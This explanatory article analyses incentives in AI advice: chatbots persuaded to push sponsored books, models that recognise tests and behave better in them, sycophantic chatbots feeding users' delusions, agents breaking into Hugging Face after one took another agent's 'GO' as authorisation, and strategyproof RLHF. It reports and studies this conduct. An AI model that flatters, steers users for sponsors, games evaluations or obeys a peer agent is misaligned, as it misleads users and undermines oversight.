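Listing the sponsored books first had little effect, either in a chat or in a search engine. The large increase came when the researchers instructed the model to persuade. This supports keeping ads out of an assistant's answers, provided that the company actually keeps them separate.

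The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by describing the others less favorably. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot added warnings to its descriptions of other books or described them flatly. The study found no such link for glowing descriptions of sponsored books, but it could hardly have detected one because nearly every sponsored book received them. Since the chatbots chose their own tactics, these links don't prove that the tactics caused participants' choices.

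A listener who knew how the chatbot worked could have picked out the sponsored books from its tone. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in its descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Since one book in five was sponsored, a book praised in this way had at least about an 86% chance of being sponsored. Only 22% of participants in the plain persuasion condition reported any bias, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored. As with the credit card stories, people seem able to reason about a speaker's stake once they suspect one, but they often don't suspect one.

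Participants may have lost little by following the chatbot. Sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of recent decades. When the researchers offered participants one dollar instead of their book, between 61% and 70% took the dollar, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuaded participants valued their books as much as the others did. But the fact that most people took the dollar also suggests that they had little interest in the book they chose, and people with weak preferences are easy to steer. Tripling the sales of a laptop that costs twice as much as an equally good one would probably be harder.

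After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions. Among those who had used the search engine, it fell by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

### What published tests reveal about an adviser

A shopper can't run thousands of trials on her chatbot, but she can look up what others have found. Developers publish system cards, which are reports on their tests of a new model, sometimes including tests for deception. Independent researchers such as Wu and colleagues also publish results. These results are messages too, and how much they should change her beliefs depends on how likely each result would be if the model did steer its users.

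Suppose a model favours sponsors in half of its real conversations. If it behaves the same way in tests, it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of never favouring a sponsor in ten tests. Ten tests without favouritism are then strong evidence that a model does not steer users towards sponsors.

The evidence is much weaker if the model can recognise a test and behaves better in one. This does not require a plan to deceive anyone. Training may have taught the model to be careful in situations that look like tests, without making it equally careful elsewhere. Suppose such a model recognises the whole set of tests with probability d, perhaps because they all use invented companies, and then favours no sponsor. However many tests the set contains, the model passes at least a share d of the time. If a model that doesn't steer always passes, the likelihood ratio of a clean result can't exceed 1/d.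 A user who starts at even odds can reach at most

P(does not steer | clean result) = 1 / (1 + d)

This limit is 91% if d is 0.1 and 67% if d is 0.5. More tests of the same kind don't raise it, but tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use do. The adviser who told the truth about a small sale because a larger one was coming posed a similar problem.

A user normally learns more from a bad result than from a good one, because a model that never steers would not produce a bad result. But a model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. It might treat an obviously artificial booking task as an exercise in following instructions, and recommend an expensive flight that it would not recommend to a real customer. The payday loan results could overstate the danger for this reason, though a developer who relied on that possibility would be taking a serious risk.

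The developer is also a speaker with a stake, because it gains if people trust its model. A system card listing three favourable tests is less convincing if the developer ran thirty and chose which to include, just as the laptop seller's best report meant less when he had ten to choose from. Hasani Balyani and colleagues limited such selection by fixing their main design before collecting any messages. Independent testers have no product to protect, but their results can quickly become outdated. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test, about a month after Wu and colleagues published it, they reported that only two of the original 23 models were still reachable.

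Even an accurate and recent test shows how a model behaves under the tester's instructions, but a shopper uses it under the operator's. Claude 4.5 Opus usually resisted a mild suggestion to favour the sponsored airline. In the book experiment, it and four other models were instructed to persuade, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models in how often people chose a sponsored book. A shopper who knows which model a store's assistant uses and has read every published test of it still doesn't know which kind of instruction the store has given it.

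## AI advisers that seek the user's approval

Some chatbots favour whatever their user already thinks, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy is harder to allow for than the bias of a booking assistant that steers every user towards a sponsored airline, because the direction of a sycophantic chatbot's bias changes from one user to the next. Sycophancy can arise when developers train a chatbot on users' feedback, since people tend to give better ratings to replies that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its model GPT-4o had leaned towards supportive but insincere replies, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

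Training of this kind makes the chatbot's goal depend on the user's current opinion. In the earlier model of a persuasive speaker, s* was the conclusion the speaker wanted the listener to reach. For a sycophantic chatbot, s* is the opinion the user has just stated, so the chatbot's message depends on the user's belief as well as on the state.

Suppose an impartial chatbot recommends a laptop 80% of the time when it suits the shopper and 20% of the time when it doesn't. A sycophantic chatbot answers the same way half the time and otherwise agrees with whatever she has said. If she has said that she likes the laptop, the sycophantic chatbot agrees 90% of the time when it suits her and 60% of the time when it doesn't. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with 4 for the impartial chatbot's. Its disagreement is as informative as the impartial chatbot's, because a reply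 chosen to please her would never disagree. She can allow for the weaker evidence from its agreement if she knows that the chatbot is sycophantic and remembers that she gave her opinion first.

### A conversation in rounds

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a long conversation between a user and a chatbot that seeks the user's approval. The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and at first considers both equally likely. In the simulation, vaccines are safe.

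In each round, the user first voices an opinion, which the model samples from her current belief. If she thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The bot then privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as the day's news stories. Each supports safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.

With probability 1 − π, the bot picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whichever piece of evidence, real or invented, will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just voiced. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

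A naive user assumes that the bot is always impartial. Each report of danger therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. She becomes more than 99% confident of this falsehood once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by 12. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1.

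At π = 1, about half of the users reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. The bot never gives them any information about vaccines, so the opinion they voice first is random, and the bot's replies then reinforce it. Once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by three, the user assigns danger a probability of 0.77 and has a 77% chance of hearing another report of danger. Even at π = 0.1, the share of users who reached 99% confidence in the falsehood was significantly higher than with an impartial bot.

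To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of invented evidence, the researchers also simulated a bot that invents evidence at random, regardless of what the user says. It misled fewer users than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero. At π = 1, the settings imply that about 23% of its users would pass 99% confidence in the false claim within 100 rounds.

### A bot that reports only true facts

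The researchers then limited the sycophantic bot to the two pieces of evidence it had drawn. It could still choose which one to show, like the seller who shows his best test report. This lowered the rate of delusional spirals, but the rate still rose with π and was above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1.

Chandra and colleagues show most of these rates only in charts, but their settings are simple enough to calculate similar rates. The table gives the chance that a naive user ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood if the conversation has no time limit. Some of these figures are higher than the simulated ones because some users need more than 100 rounds to reach 99%.

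| Sycophancy rate π | Bot may invent evidence | Bot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

The true-facts bot does less harm than a bot that invents evidence because it can't always find a true fact that supports the user. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two pieces of evidence it can choose from supports her 64% of the time. An impartial bot would give her supporting evidence 40% of the time, and one that invents evidence could always do so.

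These percentages also determine whether a user already convinced of the falsehood is likely to recover. She probably will if most of the reports she hears point to safety, which happens when π is below about 0.42 for the true-facts bot and below about 0.17 for the bot that invents evidence.

### A user who knows about sycophancy

In the last set of simulations, an informed user knows how the bot works but doesn't know π. She first treats every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about vaccines and about π after each reply. This is the earlier calculation for an adviser with a hidden interest, repeated for 100 rounds.

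On average, informed users who talked to a more sycophantic bot ended with a higher estimate of π. Users with a high estimate discounted what the bot said and stayed close to even odds on whether vaccines are safe. Those with a low estimate mostly learned that vaccines are safe.

Some informed users still became nearly certain of the falsehood. With a bot that could invent evidence, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined from π = 0.6 upwards because users soon detect a bot that nearly always agrees with them. With the true-facts bot, the rate rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. The true-facts bot misled more of the informed users than the inventing bot did, probably because it agrees less consistently, which makes the pattern harder to notice.

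All these rates are small. PPC Land notes that the scale on the charts for informed users ends at 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users.

### Are these users ideal Bayesians?

The paper's title says that delusional spirals happen "even in ideal Bayesians". The naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly, but she is wrongly certain that the bot is impartial. Like the credulous listener who gave interested advisers zero probability, she can't learn otherwise from anything the bot says.

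For a user whose model of the bot is correct, there is a strict limit on how often she can be badly misled. After each message u, she multiplies her odds on danger by P(u | dangerous) / P(u | safe). Vaccines are in fact safe, so she receives message u with probability P(u | safe), and the average multiplier is

Σᵤ P(u | safe) · P(u | dangerous) / P(u | safe) = Σᵤ P(u | dangerous) = 1

Her odds on the falsehood therefore never rise on average, whatever the bot's strategy. (A quantity that stays the same on average is called a martingale.) Suppose she starts at even odds (a value of 1) and stops listening if the odds ever reach 99. The average across all such conversations is still 1, so at most one conversation in 99 can end at 99. This bound is an instance of Ville's inequality and holds however long the conversations last.

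The naive user lacks this protection because her multipliers are wrong. At even odds with π = 1, her odds are equally likely to rise by half or fall by a third, so they rise by 8% on average. They rise faster as she becomes more convinced.

The informed user is protected if bots vary as she assumes, with every value of π equally likely. The limit of about 1% then applies to the average over all values of π, so the rate can be somewhat higher at some values if it is lower at others. This is consistent with charts that end at 1.5%.

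This supports a much weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. A user who understands the bot and is reasonably unsure about π will become almost certain of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. With a bot that she rightly believes to be impartial, she would do so 0.8% of the time, because chance alone sometimes produces a run of misleading evidence. In the simulations, some levels of sycophancy do raise the informed user's risk above her own baseline, and Chandra and colleagues argue that even a slight increase matters with a billion users. They also compare their result to the prosecutor who wins more convictions from a judge even though the judge knows his strategy. But the prosecutor only has to make the judge 50% confident of guilt, whereas the bot would have to make the user 99% confident of a falsehood.

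The protection also depends on her prior. If she assigns only a 5% probability to bots being as sycophantic as hers, the limit for her rises to about 20%. Many real users may be in this position, between the naive user and the informed one.

The headline of The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* overstates the result, since the evidence comes from simulations. The article itself is more careful and says real users are likely to behave very differently from the model. Chandra and colleagues see their ideal users as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That doesn't follow for the naive user, because a real person can suspect the chatbot, ask a doctor or be stubborn.

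### Examples that fit the user's guess

A user may be unable to tell from the evidence alone that she is wrong. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a user who states a hypothesis sampled from her belief and a chatbot that gives her an example generated from that hypothesis. The examples therefore appear exactly as often as she expected, and Batista and Griffiths prove that her belief, averaged over possible conversations, doesn't change. But over a long conversation she becomes certain of one hypothesis. If she initially gave the wrong hypotheses a total probability of 30%, she ends up certain of a wrong one 30% of the time.

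They tested the idea on 557 people using a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds they told a chatbot their guess and how confident they were, and between rounds the chatbot showed them another sequence that fitted the rule. The table shows how the results varied with how the chatbot chose the sequences.

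| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot (based on GPT-5.1) had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Participants became slightly more confident, and few found the rule. The large falls in confidence in the first two rows were mostly an improvement, since most participants had the wrong rule.

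Praise doesn't seem to have caused the problem. A fifth version of the chatbot was instructed to flatter participants but not told anything about sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, twice the share for the version without instructions. Batista and Griffiths didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance. They point out that training on approval may not be the only reason for the chatbot's behaviour, since a model may treat a stated hypothesis as a request for supporting examples.

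### Political advice

People sometimes hope for one thing and expect another, and an adviser can try to please them by confirming either. Chandra and colleagues' bot confirms the user's stated belief. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI system that has more information than the user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off she feels. It therefore tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe. It also makes its messages less responsive to the facts.

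An invented example shows why the second change matters. Suppose an AI system reports how much a tax cut will raise economic growth. It halves the true figure, then adds 1 point for a user who hopes tax cuts work and subtracts 1 for a user who hopes they don't. If the true effect is zero, two such users who take their reports at face value end up 2 points apart. A sophisticated user removes the tilt and doubles what is left. But if a random error of half a point also enters the report after the halving, doubling turns it into a full point.

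Egorov and Sonin's model leads to the same two conclusions. Sophisticated users filter out the predictable political part of the advice but still learn less than they would from an impartial adviser. Users who underestimate the system's incentive to seek their approval mistake attempts to please them for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs and they become more polarised. More sophistication doesn't always help, because users may interpret messages better but receive worse ones.

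In their model, the distortion is smaller when users already believe what they would like to be true, and matters most when they don't, as with someone who would like tax cuts to raise growth but doubts that they do. This differs from the usual worry about echo chambers, and from Chandra and colleagues' model, in which the user's existing belief drives the spiral.

These are theoretical results, but Egorov and Sonin also propose a way to measure real systems. Researchers could independently vary what a user says she wants and what she says she believes. They could then work out from the changes in the replies how responsive the system is to the facts, even though they can't change the facts themselves, such as whether a tax cut works.

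### Experiments on people

Two large experiments reached different conclusions about what sycophantic advice does to people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

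The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, participants trusted sycophantic replies more and rated them better. In an experiment with imagined conflicts, it made no difference whether the researchers said the reply came from a person or an AI system.

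In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made choices about matters such as investing, giving to others and estimating probabilities. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. In tasks with a correct answer, it also made their choices somewhat more accurate. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

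When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it still didn't drive them significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Sycophancy did harm, but the useful information in the replies outweighed it. The laptop example is similar because agreement there has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which makes it weak evidence but better than none.

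Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they compared. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with non-sycophantic advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. Sycophantic advice can be worse than impartial advice but still better than none. The studies also covered different topics, and people probably have more reason to want agreement about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment.

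The studies also seem to disagree about whether users like sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the ordinary one was already sycophantic, so users may like some agreement without wanting as much as possible. If so, companies that compete for approval have a reason to keep sycophancy at about its present level.

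That would fit Conlon and Schwardmann's measurements of 54 other models from eight companies, which show no clear trend towards more sycophancy. But they sent each model only the opening message of a conversation, so their comparison doesn't cover the long exchanges in which Chandra and colleagues' users come to hold false beliefs.

Nobody has measured a value of π that fits the simulations well. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues for a range of 50% to 70%. According to Batista and Griffiths, that study found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases, but models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 15% of cases. A bot that invents evidence half the time would be much worse than the models in that study.

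### Logs of real conversations

Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper in response to reports of people who developed outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 such cases. In one of the best-known cases, Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that the chatbot agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%, according to PPC Land's account of Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI.

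*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, as reported by themselves or their families. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. A language model labelled the messages, and on a sample it agreed with the researchers almost as well as they agreed with one another.

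The 80% figure doesn't show that sycophancy caused the delusions. The researchers recruited people who had come to harm and excluded logs without evidence of delusion, so there is no comparison group. If chatbots are equally sycophantic towards users who come to no harm, we can't learn anything about sycophancy's role from finding it in these logs. The logs do show that a chatbot can keep agreeing over thousands of messages, as assumed in the model.

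The conversations also contain things that the model leaves out. They tended to continue much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship, and such messages often appeared close to ones in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient. A longer conversation gives a sycophantic chatbot more rounds to confirm a false belief, but affection may also make the user less willing to doubt the chatbot. One user asked a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality and pasted the text into several new conversations. The chatbots in those conversations then told the user that the text had produced "emergent behavior". The user may have taken these replies as new evidence, although the earlier conversation had supplied the idea.

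Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was living in a false universe, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic, but continued to spiral. The informed user in the simulations would have moved back towards even odds after deciding that the bot was unreliable. Chandra and colleagues' model represents only people who become more sceptical when they notice sycophancy. In studies they cite, some people did so, but others accepted the sycophancy as valid or even desirable.

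## AI systems as listeners to people with a stake

A chatbot is the listener when it reads product pages, reviews and forum posts before recommending a laptop, and the writers' stakes in the outcome can affect its advice.

### What the chatbot has to infer

The vigilant listener in the earlier examples had to work out what an action was worth to itself, but a chatbot reading for a shopper has to work out what the action is worth to her. The chatbot also has to find out who wrote each text and what the writer gains. The credit card stories included the size of the bonus, but a web page may not mention one.

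Suppose the chatbot finds a recommendation by a seller who is as biased as the chatbot on commission in the first example. The recommendation has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so the chatbot should raise the probability that the laptop suits the shopper from 50% to 61%, which is too low for her to buy. If the chatbot mistakes the seller for a neutral reviewer, it will tell her the probability is 80%, and she will buy. She can't correct the mistake, because she never sees who wrote the recommendation.

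Suppose the chatbot finds five such recommendations. If the sellers judged the laptop independently, their ratios multiply to about 10 and the probability rises to 91%. If they all copied one press release, the probability stays at 61%. A chatbot that reads many pages therefore also has to judge whether the pages share a source.

Some texts contain instructions as well as claims, so a listener must also ask whether the writer has authority over it. *Under the Influence* describes an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack the company. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

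### Spied answers and referral bonuses

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu and colleagues tested whether language models take a speaker's motives into account. They first used Watson and Morgan's game, in which two players estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contains. The second player has harder pictures and either receives advice from the first or spies on the first player's answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles.

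Like people, both models moved their guesses further towards a spied answer than towards advice. They were more sensitive than people to whether the players were competing. When the researchers had the models reason step by step, the models moved more than 60% of the way in three of four cases, compared with roughly a third for people. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign of too much trust. But the first player had the easier pictures, so a large move may have been sensible, and people may move too little.

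The second experiment used the earlier stories about credit cards, houses and prescriptions, with four informants and four incentives. Each language model rated the recommended option for all sixteen combinations. In separate conversations, it rated how trustworthy each informant was and how attractive each incentive would be. The researchers fitted the Bayesian model of vigilance to these ratings and checked how well it predicted the ratings of the options.

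| Language model | Correlation with the Bayesian model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Three smaller models had correlations with the Bayesian model of between 0.29 and 0.61.

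The reasoning models did worse when asked to help a user who had received a recommendation than when asked to judge a recommendation made to themselves. DeepSeek-R1's correlation fell from 0.79 to −0.14, while those of o1 and o3-mini fell by about 0.1. The researchers ran the reasoning models only ten times in each condition, compared with at least forty for most of the other models. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

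The correlations measure how well a language model's conclusions fit its own opinions of the speaker, not whether those opinions are right. A model would score well if it wrongly considered a swindler trustworthy and rated his product highly for that reason, and badly if it correctly distrusted him but praised the product anyway.

### Three hundred YouTube sponsorships

The third experiment replaced the stories with real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 segments from YouTube videos in which the channel promotes a sponsor's product, and removed the names of brands and products. Three language models read the transcripts and rated the quality of the product, the value of the deal to the channel, and how far the channel could be trusted to consider its viewers' wellbeing. The researchers then repeated the test, also asking the models to consider why the channel was recommending the product,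 especially its intentions and incentives.

The table shows how closely the ratings of quality followed the Bayesian model, averaged over four versions of each prompt.

| Language model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt naming intentions and incentives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With the ordinary prompt, no version reached a correlation of 0.2. The added request raised the correlation in all twelve comparisons, and the rise was statistically significant in eight. Even so, a correlation of 0.2 means the Bayesian model accounts for only 4% of the variation in the ratings.

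Wu and colleagues suggest that the other material in a transcript distracts the language models from the speaker's motive. Using the prompt that named intentions and incentives, they found an average correlation of 0.20 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and 0.04 for the longest. These averages are rough, because six of the 24 correlations behind them are zero to at least fourteen decimal places. Real ratings almost never produce correlations that close to zero, so the fitted model probably made the same prediction for every transcript in those groups.

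Part of the drop from the stories to the videos may have nothing to do with vigilance. Sponsors paid all 300 speakers, so the speakers' incentives probably varied less, and could explain less, than a bonus that ranged from nothing to $1,000. The transcripts also describe the products, and a good listener should use that information as well as the speaker's motive. The researchers also suggest that the models may have been responding to signs of the speaker's competence, which the Bayesian model leaves out.

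The gain from the added request is also hard to interpret. The request told the language models to think about the same two things that the benchmark uses, so their answers moved closer to the benchmark's. Nobody checked whether the models became better at recognising good products.

### Newer models with a bad adviser

A revised version of *Under the Influence*, dated October 2026, tests six more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It measures the models' actions rather than their ratings of a product. In one task, a model chooses the best of four listings for an item while avoiding a scam. In another, it picks which of four proposed changes will safely repair software. In the third, it follows links between websites to find a safe download. The listings, scams and viruses came from real websites.

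Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and gave advice at every step. The researchers told it either to help the first model or to steer it away from that answer. The first model was told only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser.

| Task | Solved without advice | With malicious advice | With benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a safe download (4 tasks) | 79% | 29% | 83% |
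| Choosing a listing (10 tasks) | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Repairing software (10 tasks) | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Picking a listing at random would be right 25% of the time, so these models did slightly worse than chance when given malicious advice. In one task, a classic car cost about half as much as similar ones. The benevolent adviser treated the price as a reason for caution, while the malicious one presented it as a saving of more than $40,000.

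Models that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75% of the download tasks without advice and none with malicious advice, but its success rate on the software tasks fell by only 10 percentage points. Figures for single models are very uncertain because there were only four tasks of one kind and ten of each of the others, but the fall in the average across models is much too large to be chance.

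The researchers also asked the models to rate the recommended action on a scale from −1 to 1 before seeing its result. The average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for benevolent advice. They conclude that the models can recognise bad advice but trust the adviser too readily. The ratings show that the models can recognise bad advice when asked to, but like the people who chose sponsored books, they may not otherwise consider whether the advice is bad.

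This adviser's goal was to make the listener fail, whereas a seller only wants a sale, so a typical advert would probably do less damage. The adviser in these results was also an AI, not a person with a stake.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Skepticism* that a prompt based on a Bayesian model of teaching makes language models better at judging a tutor's motives, but the paper can't count as independent evidence that using such Bayesian models improves vigilance. All thirty correlations it gives for ten existing language models match Wu and colleagues' to three decimal places, although the two papers describe different tasks, and separate experiments would not produce identical figures. The paper also tests the same older models.

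### Keeping the adviser's words out of the decision

To make models more vigilant, *Under the Influence* splits the decision into separate queries. The first extracts the action the adviser recommends. The second rates that action from −1 to 1 without access to the adviser's words, and the third chooses an action without any advice. A formula then turns the rating, v, into an estimate p of the probability that the adviser means well. The model follows the advice only if p is higher than τ, its usual success rate without advice.

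The estimate starts at 1/2. Bayes' rule would move it to (1 + v)/2, but the formula takes only part of that step, and a smaller part when the rating is close to zero. With the researchers' settings, the first piece of advice gives

p = 1/2 + (|v|/2) · [(1 + v)/2 − 1/2] = 1/2 + v|v|/4

A rating of −0.6 lowers p to 0.41, and a rating of 0.9 raises it to 0.70. A model that succeeds 67% of the time alone will therefore follow advice only if the rating is above about 0.82. After one piece of advice, p always lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so a model with τ = 0.2 follows all advice, however bad, and a model with τ = 0.8 follows none. The results for the listings and the software fit this. At τ = 0.2, models solved every task with benevolent advice and none with malicious advice, and at τ = 0.8 they did about as well as without advice.

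The researchers compared this procedure with a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative.

| Safeguard | Solved with malicious advice | Solved with benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Separate queries and formula | 67% | 74% |

The procedure comes close to ignoring advice altogether. The models solved 71% of the tasks with no adviser, and with the procedure a bad adviser lowers that by 4 percentage points while a good one raises it by 3. Their description of the procedure as largely keeping the benefits of good advice is therefore generous. If the model rated an adviser's suggestions highly several times in a row, p could rise further, but the listing and software tasks allowed only one choice each.

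The procedure also needs accurate ratings. In a box-pushing puzzle, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple warning protected them better than the procedure did.

### When feedback is a message

The methods so far require the listener to estimate what each speaker wants. Sometimes whoever runs the system can instead choose rules under which a speaker gains nothing by misreporting his preferences. The listener can then believe the report without knowing the speaker's motives.

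This approach applies well to the people who help train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A labeler who cares how the finished model behaves is a speaker with a stake. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), labelers have a reason to act strategically once they understand how the developer combines their judgments.

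*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-person example. To illustrate its numbers, suppose two labelers help train a shop's assistant. The first works for a laptop maker and cares only about how prominently an answer features the maker's products. The second cares only about how well the answer compares prices. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 on prominence and 0 on comparison. The developer picks the answer with the higher total value to the two labelers.

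If both labelers are honest, A is worth 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and B is worth 3/4, so the developer picks A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike price comparisons as much as he likes prominence, his reported value for A falls to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and the total for A falls to 1/2. The developer then picks B, which raises the first labeler's true benefit from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the second labeler's from 1/2 to 0.

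Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting their preferences. They show that two existing methods designed to combine different people's preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can remove almost all the benefit of one of these methods. This result is theoretical, and the researchers did not measure how often real labelers misreport.

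### Taking the median

Their own method estimates how much weight each labeler gives to each feature of a reply and uses the median weight instead of the average. Suppose three labelers disagree about whether the assistant should promote the maker's laptops. A labeler with a positive weight wants it to. Each labeler gains their weight if the assistant promotes the laptops and loses it if the assistant avoids them. The second and third labelers have weights of −0.2 and −0.3.

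If the first labeler's true weight is 0.4, the three weights add up to −0.1, so the assistant should avoid promotion. If the assistant averages the reported weights, she can change the result by claiming a weight of 1. If it uses the median instead, any positive number she reports leaves the middle value at −0.2, so exaggerating doesn't help her.

But her weight may really be 1. In that case the assistant should promote the laptops, but it won't if it follows the median. The table gives the total benefit to the three labelers in both cases, along with the results of a third rule, under which the assistant follows one labeler chosen at random.

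| First labeler's true weight | Best possible | Averaging, if she claims 1 | Median | One labeler at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.03 |
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.17 |

The median is safe because it disregards how strongly she claims to feel, and it makes mistakes for the same reason.

The protection also depends on the strong assumption that the developer can adjust each feature of the replies independently. The earlier choice between A and B violates this assumption, since the only way to get more prominence was to give up the price comparison. The developer also has to estimate each labeler's weights from a limited number of comparisons, so labelers can still gain slightly by misreporting. The upper bound on this gain halves when each labeler makes four times as many comparisons.

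Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best possible result as the number of labelers and comparisons grows. They assume that the median preference is close to the average when there are many labelers. That is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority cares much more than the majority. The method would give the same wrong answer for a thousand labelers divided in the same proportions as the three in the second row.

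### The price of honesty

Without an assumption about which replies are possible, ensuring honesty can reduce the value of the chosen reply far more. Suppose five labelers each have a different favourite reply, worth 1 to them. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99, and care almost nothing for the rest. The second choice is worth 4.95 in total, and any one person's favourite about 1. By a theorem about voting, a strategyproof rule must either follow one voter's favourite, choose within a fixed pair of options, or pick at random between rules of these two kinds. No such rule reliably finds the shared second choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to show that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible method.

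Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a rule that picks a labeler at random for each question and follows her answer. A labeler has no reason to lie, because her report matters only when she is picked, and then she gets what she asked for. They prove that in the worst case, when a small group cares intensely and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, the possible loss has no limit. Real disagreements may be milder. On four sets of real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who compared chatbot replies, the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible benefit.

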